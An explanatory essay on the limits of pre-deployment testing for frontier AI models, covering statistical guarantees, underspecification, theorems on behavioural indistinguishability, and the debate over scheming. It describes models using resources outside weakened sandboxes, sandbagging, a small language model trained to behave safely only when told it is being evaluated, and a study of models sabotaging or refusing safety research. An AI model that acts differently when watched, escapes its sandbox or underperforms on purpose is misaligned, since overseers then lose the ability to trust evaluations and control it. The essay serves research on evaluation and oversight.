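# What passing a test suite can certify about a frontier AI model

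## What a held-out test shows and what a pre-deployment test suite is

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its release to judge how it will behave afterwards. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI test their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and publish many of the results in documents called system cards. The tests are a finite set of questions, programming tasks, hostile prompts and simulated work assignments, while customers can give the released model any task, including ones the testers never wrote down. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. How far they can rely on the results depends on what the results certify. To certify here means to support a stated claim about deployment, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions.

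Machine learning has long had one test that certifies something in this strict sense, and the newer practice is easiest to understand beside it.

### The guarantee behind a held-out score

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label new ones, such as by naming the objects in photographs. The developer treats the labelled photographs as draws from a probability distribution $P$, the training distribution. Before training, the developer sets aside a random subset of them, and after training counts the classifier's errors on that subset. This is called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) validation, because the held-out examples are independent draws from the same $P$ as the training data.

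The developer wants to know the expected risk of the predictor $f$,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

the average loss $\ell$ over an endless supply of fresh examples from $P$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expected risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, since nobody has the whole of $P$. What the developer can compute is the average loss $\hat R_n(f)$ on $n$ held-out examples, and an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For losses between 0 and 1,

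$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_n(f) - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose the classifier mislabels 800 of 10,000 held-out photographs, an error rate of 8%. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40)/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, so with 95% confidence the true error rate lies between about 6.6% and 9.4%. The method has been so useful to the field because the calculation does not depend on how the classifier works. It holds equally for a one-line formula and a network with billions of parameters.

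The guarantee requires that future examples come from the same distribution $P$ as the held-out sample, and that the held-out sample played no part in choosing $f$. If a hospital buys a new kind of camera after validation, the old interval still holds for photographs from the old cameras but doesn't cover those from the new one. If a developer trains a thousand classifiers and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score is partly luck, and the inequality in this form no longer applies to the chosen classifier. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error, so a classifier with an 8% error rate could be nearly perfect on most photographs and very poor on a small group of them.

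### Equal scores, different predictors

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a predictor. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk on $P$. They write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for this set of near-equivalent predictors, a subset of the class $\mathcal{F}$ of everything the pipeline could represent. Underspecification causes problems only when the predictors in $\mathcal{F}^*$ generalize differently to inputs from other distributions. Their held-out scores are too similar to distinguish them, so if a pipeline selects on that score alone, which predictor it returns depends on arbitrary details of training.

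The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues comes from epidemiology. In a standard epidemic model with transmission rate $\beta$ and an infectious period of $D$ days, early case counts grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. If cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, the counts fit both a disease with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ and one with $D = 20$ and $\beta = 0.15$. In the model, the five-day disease peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the twenty-day disease with about 30%. The peaks in the two forecasts they plot differ by orders of magnitude.

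An older explanation of failure in deployment is that the training data conflict with the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. Because ink predicts cancer in such data, the best possible predictor on $P$ must use it, and every well-trained copy will have the same defect when the ink is absent. With underspecification, by contrast, $\mathcal{F}^*$ may contain a predictor that behaves as intended and scores as well as any other, but nothing in the pipeline favors it. Retraining the model several times can distinguish the two failures, because a conflict in the data degrades all the copies alike, while underspecification makes them diverge.

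They ran this experiment by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. They also took a larger classifier called BiT, already trained on a much bigger image collection, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting weights. They then tested all the copies on the usual held-out test and on harder tests that used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruptions and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar kinds of objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

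| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (1.3) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies scored nearly the same on the held-out test. On pixelated images, the spread in scores between ResNet-50 copies was more than twenty times as large as on the held-out test, and a copy's held-out score did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted images. The spread was small for changes in brightness, so the training task determined some behavior outside $P$ but not all of it. Two ResNet-50 copies also gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet test images on average and to 51% of the ObjectNet images, although their ObjectNet accuracies were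 nearly the same.

D'Amour and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on BERT, an early language model, that is closer to present concerns than the one on image classifiers. They trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to a task of judging how similar two sentences are. Agreement with human judges ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between a copy's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The task scores would not have revealed this wider spread. A frontier developer cannot cheaply train 49 other versions of a model that took months and a fortune to produce, so a comparable spread, if there is one, goes undetected.

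The proposed remedy is the stress test, an evaluation on inputs designed to check a stated expectation about behavior. A stratified test compares results across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test changes the distribution in a known way, for example by corrupting photographs. A contrastive test alters one feature of a single input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Each can expose a difference between predictors that i.i.d. validation misses, but only along the dimension its designer thought of.

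### What a developer runs before release

The test suite for a frontier model is mostly stress tests. Developers cannot draw its items at random from future use, which does not yet exist, and a good score at predicting held-out text would be little evidence of whether the model helps someone build a weapon. Nearly all of the tests are behavioral evaluations, which judge a model only by its outputs and actions. They fall into a few kinds, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) has examples of each.

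Capability tests measure what the model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. Anthropic sorts the results by thresholds. In biology and chemistry, it treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. One reason it gives is that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. In cybersecurity, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3% of the 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in a benchmark, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%.

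Other capability tests measure what experts can do with the model's help. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one from the Mythos 5.2 card. Teams of specialists had 16 hours to produce research reports with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The blogger agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have reversed it. The complaint matters for certification because readers cannot check whether the evidence meets a threshold that has no stated criterion.

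Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when left to act. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Other propensity tests count refusals. Among the models Anthropic compared as software agents, without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often.

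In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers to search for a model's failures. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning as the usual methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed sets of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, and for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads. A red-teaming result is different in kind from a score. When Anthropic writes that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, how much that shows depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

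Outside evaluators, who have less of a stake in the outcome, repeat some of this work. The GPT-6 Astra card includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research. UK AISI also examined Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, and a group called Frontier Design.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exercise in detail. It tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research. Each model worked as a coding assistant inside a simulated AI company, while another language model played the user and wrote the tools' responses. The team varied the purpose of the research, the kind of task, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research concerned the model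 itself and so threatened to replace it. Switching that threat on and off while holding the rest fixed is a contrastive stress test. An automatic grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of them and found that every run in the sample was a false alarm. The team confirmed no sabotage by any model, though two models often refused to help with safety research that they described as concerning.

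### Three claims that a passed suite might certify

Developers already separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses "safety-relevant behaviors" separately from dual-use capabilities. OpenAI's card for its earlier GPT-5.6 models reports that, in testing, they could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help, and that they tended more than their predecessor to go beyond what the user intended. A further division is useful for certification because a passed suite can support three different statements.

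The most modest claim a test suite can support is a bound on the failure rate over a named distribution: with a stated confidence, the model fails on at most a stated fraction of situations drawn from $Q$. This is i.i.d. validation applied to $Q$, and Hoeffding's inequality holds unchanged if the test items are a random sample from $Q$ and had no role in shaping the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that answers 60% of a standardized set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from standardized sets. Opus 5.5's 3.3% is likewise a rate for scenarios of the kind Anthropic wrote. Estimating the rate for customers' work requires an additional assumption about how the two populations relate, and measuring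 very rare failures requires far more trials than most suites contain.

The claim that a model lacks a capability is stronger. It means that nobody with given resources can get the model to do a given thing. OpenAI's finding about hardened targets can be read this way. Here the model passes by failing at the task, and the claim covers methods of elicitation, which are the prompts, tools and further training people use to bring out a model's best performance. Testers don't draw a random sample of these methods, because there is no distribution to draw from. One success proves that the capability exists, which is why Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A failure is evidence against the methods the testers tried, and how much it shows about other methods is open to argument. The claim also depends on which system is being tested.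 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model, with stricter safeguards around Fable, so "Fable will not do this" may be true where "the model cannot do this" is false.

The claim that a model has no harmful goal is the broadest, because it concerns the reasons for the model's conduct and so covers every situation where those reasons would operate, including ones where the model could do damage unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests which tempt a model to misbehave can reveal a bad goal but can never give robust evidence of a good one. Souly and colleagues similarly caution that, despite their own clean result, a model might sabotage research only where it was highly confident of escaping detection. A model's goals can also undermine the other claims, since a model that deliberately underperforms on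 a hacking test, a behavior known as sandbagging, would make a dangerous capability look absent.

Anthropic's system cards show that a conclusion about a model's goals can depend only loosely on any particular test score. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The card cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations were designed to measure skill, and the evidence about propensity came from accidents in running them.

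As models improve, developers can no longer justify a release by showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. OpenAI concluded that both models in its November release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework (system card, quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For cybersecurity, the case for releasing them has to rest on safeguards and on how the models tend to behave.

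## The argument that finite tests leave behavior open

If the case for releasing a model rests on how it tends to behave, it depends on inferring behavior that nobody has seen yet from behavior that testers observed. One argument is that tests alone cannot support this inference. Korzekwa (2023) made an informal version of this argument to policymakers in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, claiming that an AI's behavior in testing does not reliably indicate its behavior once deployed, and that regulators who check the finished product and then allow its release, as they might with a car, will therefore miss the main risks.

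The full argument is about policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action a system might take, given everything it has seen so far.

1. A test suite reaches only finitely many situations.
2. For any policy that passes, many other policies act identically in all of those situations.
3. Some of these other policies act harmfully in situations that arise in deployment.
4. Nothing in the test procedure favors the safe policies over the harmful ones.
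5. Therefore, passing the suite does not certify that the model will act safely in deployment.

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about cases not yet observed. The underspecified pipelines that D'Amour and colleagues describe are an example, with a held-out score as the evidence.

### Two payment agents with identical test results

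Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent must ask a supervisor about every invoice above $10,000. Before giving it real money, the company tests it on 2,000 simulated invoices, including duplicates, forgeries and invoices with altered bank details. A script plays the supervisor and answers each request with "approve" or "refuse". Two policies could differ only in how they treat the answer. The cautious policy pays only if the supervisor approves, and the permissive policy pays unless the supervisor refuses.

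| Supervisor's answer | Simulated invoices | Cautious policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,400 | Pays | Pays |
| Refuse | 600 | Holds | Holds |
| No answer | 0 | Holds | Pays |

When supervisors answer every request, the company's logs look the same whichever policy the agent follows. But real supervisors fall ill and go on leave. If one invoice in 200 gets no answer and the company handles 10,000 large invoices a month, an agent following the permissive policy sends 50 payments a month that nobody approved. It could do this without a bad motive, because it may have learned its rule in training, where supervisors always answered.

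Passing the suite is still evidence. Suppose that before the test the company gave the cautious policy a probability of 60%, the permissive one 5%, and various careless policies that would have failed the suite the remaining 35%. A clean pass rules out the careless policies and raises the other two to 60/65, or 92%, and 5/65, or 8%. The company is right to be much more confident in its agent. But the odds between the cautious and the permissive policy are still 12 to 1, because both policies made the observed results equally likely. Another 20,000 invoices with the same script would not change those odds.

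The harm in this example also depends on the company, since the same agent would be safe in an office where somebody always answers. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to using benchmark scores as evidence about deployed systems, because the benchmarks score a model's outputs under fixed inputs.

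### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the argument into a theorem. An evaluation regime $E$ is a finite protocol that can produce only a limited set of interaction histories $\mathcal{H}_E$, out of the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all possible ones. An alignment hypothesis $\theta$ is a complete account of how the agent behaves everywhere, and $\Theta$ is the set of hypotheses under consideration. Each hypothesis has a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$ when the agent also receives a signal $z$. The signal stands for anything that correlates with being tested, such as the format of a prompt. Two hypotheses are equivalent under $E$ if they give the same probability to every dataset the evaluator could collect. The indistinguishability set of the true hypothesis $\theta^*$ contains everything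 equivalent to it:

$$\mathcal{I}(E,\theta^*) = \{\theta \in \Theta : P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta^*}(D)\ \text{for all}\ D \in \mathcal{D}_E\}.$$

The theorem has three assumptions. The evaluator observes behavior only on the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$. The set $\Theta$ contains policies that can condition on $z$. And there are two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, whose policies coincide on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and diverge outside it. Santos-Grueiro concludes that no behavioral test using $E$ can tell $\theta$ from $\theta'$. The proof splits the probability of a history $h$ into the evaluator's part and the agent's part. Let $q(h)$ be the product of the probabilities with which the protocol supplies each input, and let $c_i$ be everything the agent has seen before its action $a_i$. Averaging over the signals that the regime produces gives

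$$P_\theta(h) = q(h)\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\prod_{i} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid c_i, z)\Big].$$

The evaluator's protocol fixes $q(h)$ and the signals, so neither depends on $\theta$. The only other factor is the policy, which by assumption is the same for $\theta$ and $\theta'$ throughout the test. The two products are therefore equal, and so are the distributions over data.

The third assumption already contains nearly all of the result. If two policies agree on every test and differ elsewhere, the tests cannot separate them, and the proof only confirms this. The conclusion also does not require the signal $z$, since the two payment agents satisfy the theorem without recognizing tests.

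The signal is a further reason why more testing may not help. If every test contains some telltale mark, a policy can treat the same request one way when the mark is present and another way when it is absent. A tester who sent every possible request, always with the mark, would still miss the difference. Santos-Grueiro applies the definition equally to a model that has overfitted to the format of tests and to one that behaves strategically, since both behave the same inside the regime.

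The same framework also gives testers a positive result. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the regime, test or deployment, with equal prior probability, and let $Z$ be everything the agent can observe. The mutual information $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ measures how much those observations reveal about the regime. If $V$ is the total variation distance between the agent's behavior in the two regimes, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, then

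$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;\mathbf{R})}.$$

An agent whose observations reveal nothing about whether it is being tested or deployed must behave the same way in both cases. But the bound is demanding in practice. To guarantee that behavior shifts by no more than one percentage point, a tester would have to keep the leak below 0.00005 nats (units of information), whereas the leak is 0.69 nats for an agent that always recognizes a test. And because $Z$ includes the task itself, any kind of task found only in deployment counts as a leak. For example, if a supervisor never answers, the agent can tell that the invoice is not one of the 2,000 used in testing.

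### A model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro gives two demonstrations. One is a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing fatal lava tiles. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the 1,000 test layouts, but are present only half of the time in deployment. One policy is hand-written to always avoid the lava, and another to take a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first policy failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.381%.

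The other demonstration uses a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is small and has openly available weights. Santos-Grueiro took prompts from an existing safety dataset and made two training examples from each. One began with an instruction announcing an evaluation, and its correct output was the label "REFUSE". The other began with an instruction announcing deployment, and its correct output was "COMPLY". Training took about 1,500 examples and one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on a single graphics processor. On new prompts, the model chose the trained label 100% of the time under both instructions. An auditor who always used the evaluation instruction would have seen the model refuse every time.

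Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning. The model gave the intended label in 459 of 2,880 trials (15.9%). Half of the trials used wording that implied evaluation, and half used wording that implied deployment.

| Reworded instruction implied | Trials | "REFUSE" | "COMPLY" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 1,440 | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 1,440 | 501 | 1 | 938 |

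The paper treats the fall from 100% to 15.9% as a measure of how poorly the evaluation determines the policy, but the breakdown suggests a simpler explanation, that the model had tied the switch to particular phrases. Without those phrases, the "COMPLY" behavior almost disappeared. Two-thirds of the outputs contained no valid label, and the model refused slightly more often under deployment wording than under evaluation wording. An auditor could also have exposed the original switch by omitting the evaluation instruction once.

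The experiment shows that a present-day model can have the kind of policy the theorem requires, and that standard training can produce it. Santos-Grueiro also concludes that training's bias toward simple solutions does not overcome the limits of testing, because ordinary optimization found the conditional policy easily. This conclusion goes too far, since the training data rewarded the switch in every example. People who rely on the simplicity bias claim that training will not produce a hidden switch when the data do not reward one, and the experiment did not test that claim.

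### Situations out of reach and situations that are rare

A finite number of tests can support a conclusion about an unlimited number of cases, contrary to what the argument's opening premise implies. In the image classification example, 10,000 photographs supported a conclusion about an endless supply because every photograph in that supply had some chance of being sampled. The simulated invoices fail because an unanswered request had no chance of appearing. The problem arises when deployment goes outside the support of the test procedure, which is the set of situations the procedure can reach with non-zero probability.

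*Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. The claim to certify is that the risk of policy $\pi$ in deployment is at most $r$, or $R_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \le r$. Suppose there is a set of histories $B$ that the evaluator can never reach. An unsafe policy can then copy a safe one on every history the evaluator can reach and fail on $B$. The two policies produce transcripts with the same probabilities, so any decision rule that passes the safe policy 95% of the time also passes the unsafe one 95% of the time, however many episodes the evaluator runs.

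If the evaluator reaches $B$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in each episode, detecting a difference between the two policies is possible but takes many episodes. The policies' transcripts have the same distribution until an episode reaches $B$, and the chance that any of $n$ episodes reaches it is at most $n\varepsilon$. A fixed chance of detection therefore requires a number of episodes at least proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ (Liu's $\Omega(1/\varepsilon)$). If the company's script left one simulated request in 5,000 unanswered, a suite of 2,000 invoices would probably include no unanswered requests, but a suite several times larger than 5,000 would very likely include at least one.

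Liu's statement is more useful than Santos-Grueiro's for judging an actual test suite, because it separates a gap that money can close from one that it cannot. It also makes explicit that the impossibility holds only if the admissible class of policies "permits off-support variation", meaning that behavior on untested histories can vary while behavior on tested ones stays fixed.

What the tests can establish depends heavily on that class of policies. Suppose the company knew that its agent always consulted the supervisor above some fixed dollar amount and never below it. Two tests, in which the agent does not ask at $9,999 and does ask at $10,001, would then establish what it does at every lower and higher amount. Without that knowledge, they establish only what it does at those two amounts. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests could in principle identify a policy from a severely restricted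 class, such as linear policies or ones without memory. Large neural networks are far less restricted. But a network could represent many more policies than its training is likely to produce, and the theorems leave open which of these two sets an evaluator should consider.

### Whether the argument proves too much

An engineer who sees an elevator cable hold five tons certifies it for any lighter load. She has tested only one of infinitely many weights, and it is logically possible for a cable to hold five tons and snap at three. The argument from finite tests would therefore seem to invalidate her certificate along with the AI developer's. Since her certificate is plainly reasonable, something in the argument must be wrong, or at least overstated.

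The premise that nothing favors the safe policy is too strong. The test results don't favor the ordinary cable over the strange one, but the engineer also knows how steel behaves, from a great deal of evidence unrelated to this cable. She bases her certificate on both the test and that knowledge. The argument is sound for test results alone, but it gives no reason to think that certification is impossible for someone with comparable knowledge of AI models.

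Nobody has a theory of large neural networks that predicts their behavior in new situations nearly as reliably as engineers can predict the strain in steel. Unlike a cable, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being inspected. Santos-Grueiro stresses that the choice of test can influence how the agent behaves during it, so the evaluator cannot assume that the measurement is neutral.

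Korzekwa describes a case of this from simulated evolution that predates modern language models. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating there. Because Ofria used the test to select which organisms survived, the procedure in this case favored the wrong kind of policy.

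### The dispute over counting

The remaining defense of testing is that training makes strange behavior on untested inputs unlikely, much as metallurgy makes it unlikely in a cable under untested loads. Neural networks do generalize, and mostly in the ways their developers want. If training strongly favors coherent policies, it does not matter that many strange policies would also have passed the tests.

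This question became a public dispute over "scheming", in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out a counting argument for expecting it. Many different hidden goals would lead a model to behave well in training, while relatively few honest motivations would, so training could select from "more" schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks cannot generalize at all.

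The example given for this argument is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 problems, so 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008 functions answer all 992 correctly. The fraction of these that also get more than half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard software to compute. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but in fact such networks learn to add.

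Networks that do well on their training data and badly on new data do exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers with an extra reward for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on held-out data, where guessing would score 50%. Their weights were close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. So the premise that many policies agree on the observed cases is true of real networks, but ordinary training rarely produces the bad ones.

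Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them, because its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. They add that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. For example, networks are biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior abruptly on a subtle cue. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

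Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that counting does predict generalization if one counts the ways to specify a program rather than the functions that programs compute. A simple program leaves more of the available memory free to take any value. In an idealized network with room for 100,000 bits, storing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,000 bits and leaves $2^{86{,}000}$ ways to fill the rest. A routine for addition that takes 2,000 bits leaves $2^{98{,}000}$. Adders therefore outnumber lookup tables by a factor of roughly $2^{12{,}000}$, and counting programs this way amounts to favoring simple ones.

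Byrnes argues that this corrected count does not rule out schemers. A sufficiently capable planner with almost any goal would give the right answers in training because doing so serves that goal, so its training performance does little to narrow down which goal it has. He limits this argument to powerful future systems that can already plan and deceive, and doubts that it describes present language models well. He also grants that deception requires extra computation, which is some evidence against it, though possibly very little.

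A later post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), traces the disagreement to the choice of what to count. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the chord is picked. A commenter objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space, unless one builds specific information into the space. The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal smarter than a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs constantly. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but thinks it should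 carry less weight the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

The argument about finite tests doesn't require most of the policies that pass to be harmful. Relative numbers matter for Carlsmith's argument because it concludes that a schemer is *likely*, but a certificate fails if even one harmful policy that would pass the tests has a probability too large to ignore. Belrose and Pope give good reason to dismiss most of the policies a philosopher could invent, such as a payment agent that steals only on Tuesdays in March. Their essay doesn't help us tell a cautious agent, which pays only if someone approves, from a permissive one, which pays unless someone refuses. The two rules are about equally simple, and training with supervisors who always answer rewards them equally. D'Amour and colleagues found an empirical counterpart in copies of ResNet-50 that diverged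 on pixelated images.

### Testers who choose their inputs

The arithmetic of rare failures applies when an evaluator samples situations at random, but a red-teamer searches for failures. A red-teamer who reads the payment agent's instructions and tests what happens when the supervisor is away will find the permissive policy in one attempt, whereas random sampling of real invoices would take about 200 attempts on average. In Liu's terms, a skilled attacker raises $\varepsilon$ and sometimes adds to the support a situation that was outside it.

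Adaptive attackers have a larger advantage when a failure is guessable or leaves clues. They can improve a partly successful jailbreak because they learn something from each attempt. If an agent misbehaved only on invoices with one twelve-digit reference number, attackers would learn almost nothing from failed attempts and would do little better than guessing at random among a trillion possibilities. Santos-Grueiro adds that even adaptive red-teaming is recognizable by its typical inputs and constraints, and concludes that it can find failures but cannot certify their absence.

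Hoeffding's inequality assumes a random sample, so it does not apply to inputs that red-teamers choose. If they break a model in 3% of attempts, that rate does not estimate how often customers will see a failure. If they never break it, the result is reasonable evidence about similar attackers but poor evidence about accidents, which come from combinations of circumstances that nobody was trying to produce.

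### Bridge assumptions

Liu calls the missing element a bridge assumption, which links the histories an evaluator can observe to those that occur in deployment. Liu names three ways to supply this link: extending the support of the tests, restricting the structure of what the system can do, and adding trusted evidence that is not behavioral. A limit on how often deployment reaches untested situations can also supply it, because the claim to certify is a limit $r$ on total risk. Each of these has a counterpart for the payment agent.

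| Bridge assumption | For the payment agent | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reach every kind of situation that matters | The company adds requests that the simulated supervisor never answers | A reviewed list of the ways in which a real approval can go wrong |
| The system cannot take the harmful action | The bank rejects any transfer without a recorded approval | Inspection and testing of the bank's software |
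| Other evidence excludes the harmful policy | Training records include many absent supervisors, with a penalty for paying | Reliable records, and evidence that such training usually works |
| Deployment rarely reaches the untested situation | Fewer than one request in 10,000 goes unanswered | Logs of how supervisors have responded in the past |

These bridge assumptions differ greatly in strength. The bank's check would make the permissive policy harmless even if the agent had it, and an engineer can verify the check without any theory of neural networks. A list of situations can miss those its writers didn't think of, and stress tests have the same weakness. Relying on training's general bias toward simplicity is also a bridge assumption. The evidence for it is good where deployment resembles training, but much weaker for a capable agent in circumstances its developers never considered.

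The breadth of the claim matters as much. The company can write down the assumptions behind "this agent will not send unapproved payments" and check most of them. For "this model has no harmful goal", the assumption has to cover every situation in which a goal might show itself, and experts disagree about it before anyone runs a test. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at about 0.1% or less from the start, so for them a clean report mainly reduces the worry about ordinary faults. On Byrnes's account, a sufficiently capable planner with almost any goal would have produced the same clean report. More tests of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, since the results fit both views equally well.

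## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

If a failure can appear in testing but seldom does, ruling it out is a matter of counting. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a single test brings out the failure, and suppose that each test is an independent draw from the situations the model will meet in deployment. One test misses the failure with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so $m$ tests all miss it with probability

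$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

An evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of missing the failure needs $e^{-m\varepsilon} = 0.05$, which gives $m = \ln(20)/\varepsilon \approx 3/\varepsilon$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, $m$ clean tests support the claim that the failure rate is below $3/m$ with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were $3/m$ or higher, a clean run would happen at most one time in twenty. For rare failures, this bound is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. After 3,000 clean tests, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.1%, while Hoeffding's inequality puts it only below 2.5%.

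| Failure rate | Clean tests needed (95%) | Failures a day at 1 million uses | Failures a day at 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.1 | 100 |

The same failure rate can be negligible for one product and serious for another, depending on how many requests each handles. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* contrasts the thousands of examples in a typical evaluation with the billions of queries a deployed model might process every day. At a billion queries a day, 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out a million failures a day. The payment agent from the previous section handles 10,000 large invoices a month, so a failure rate of 1 in 10 million would mean about one bad payment every 83 years.

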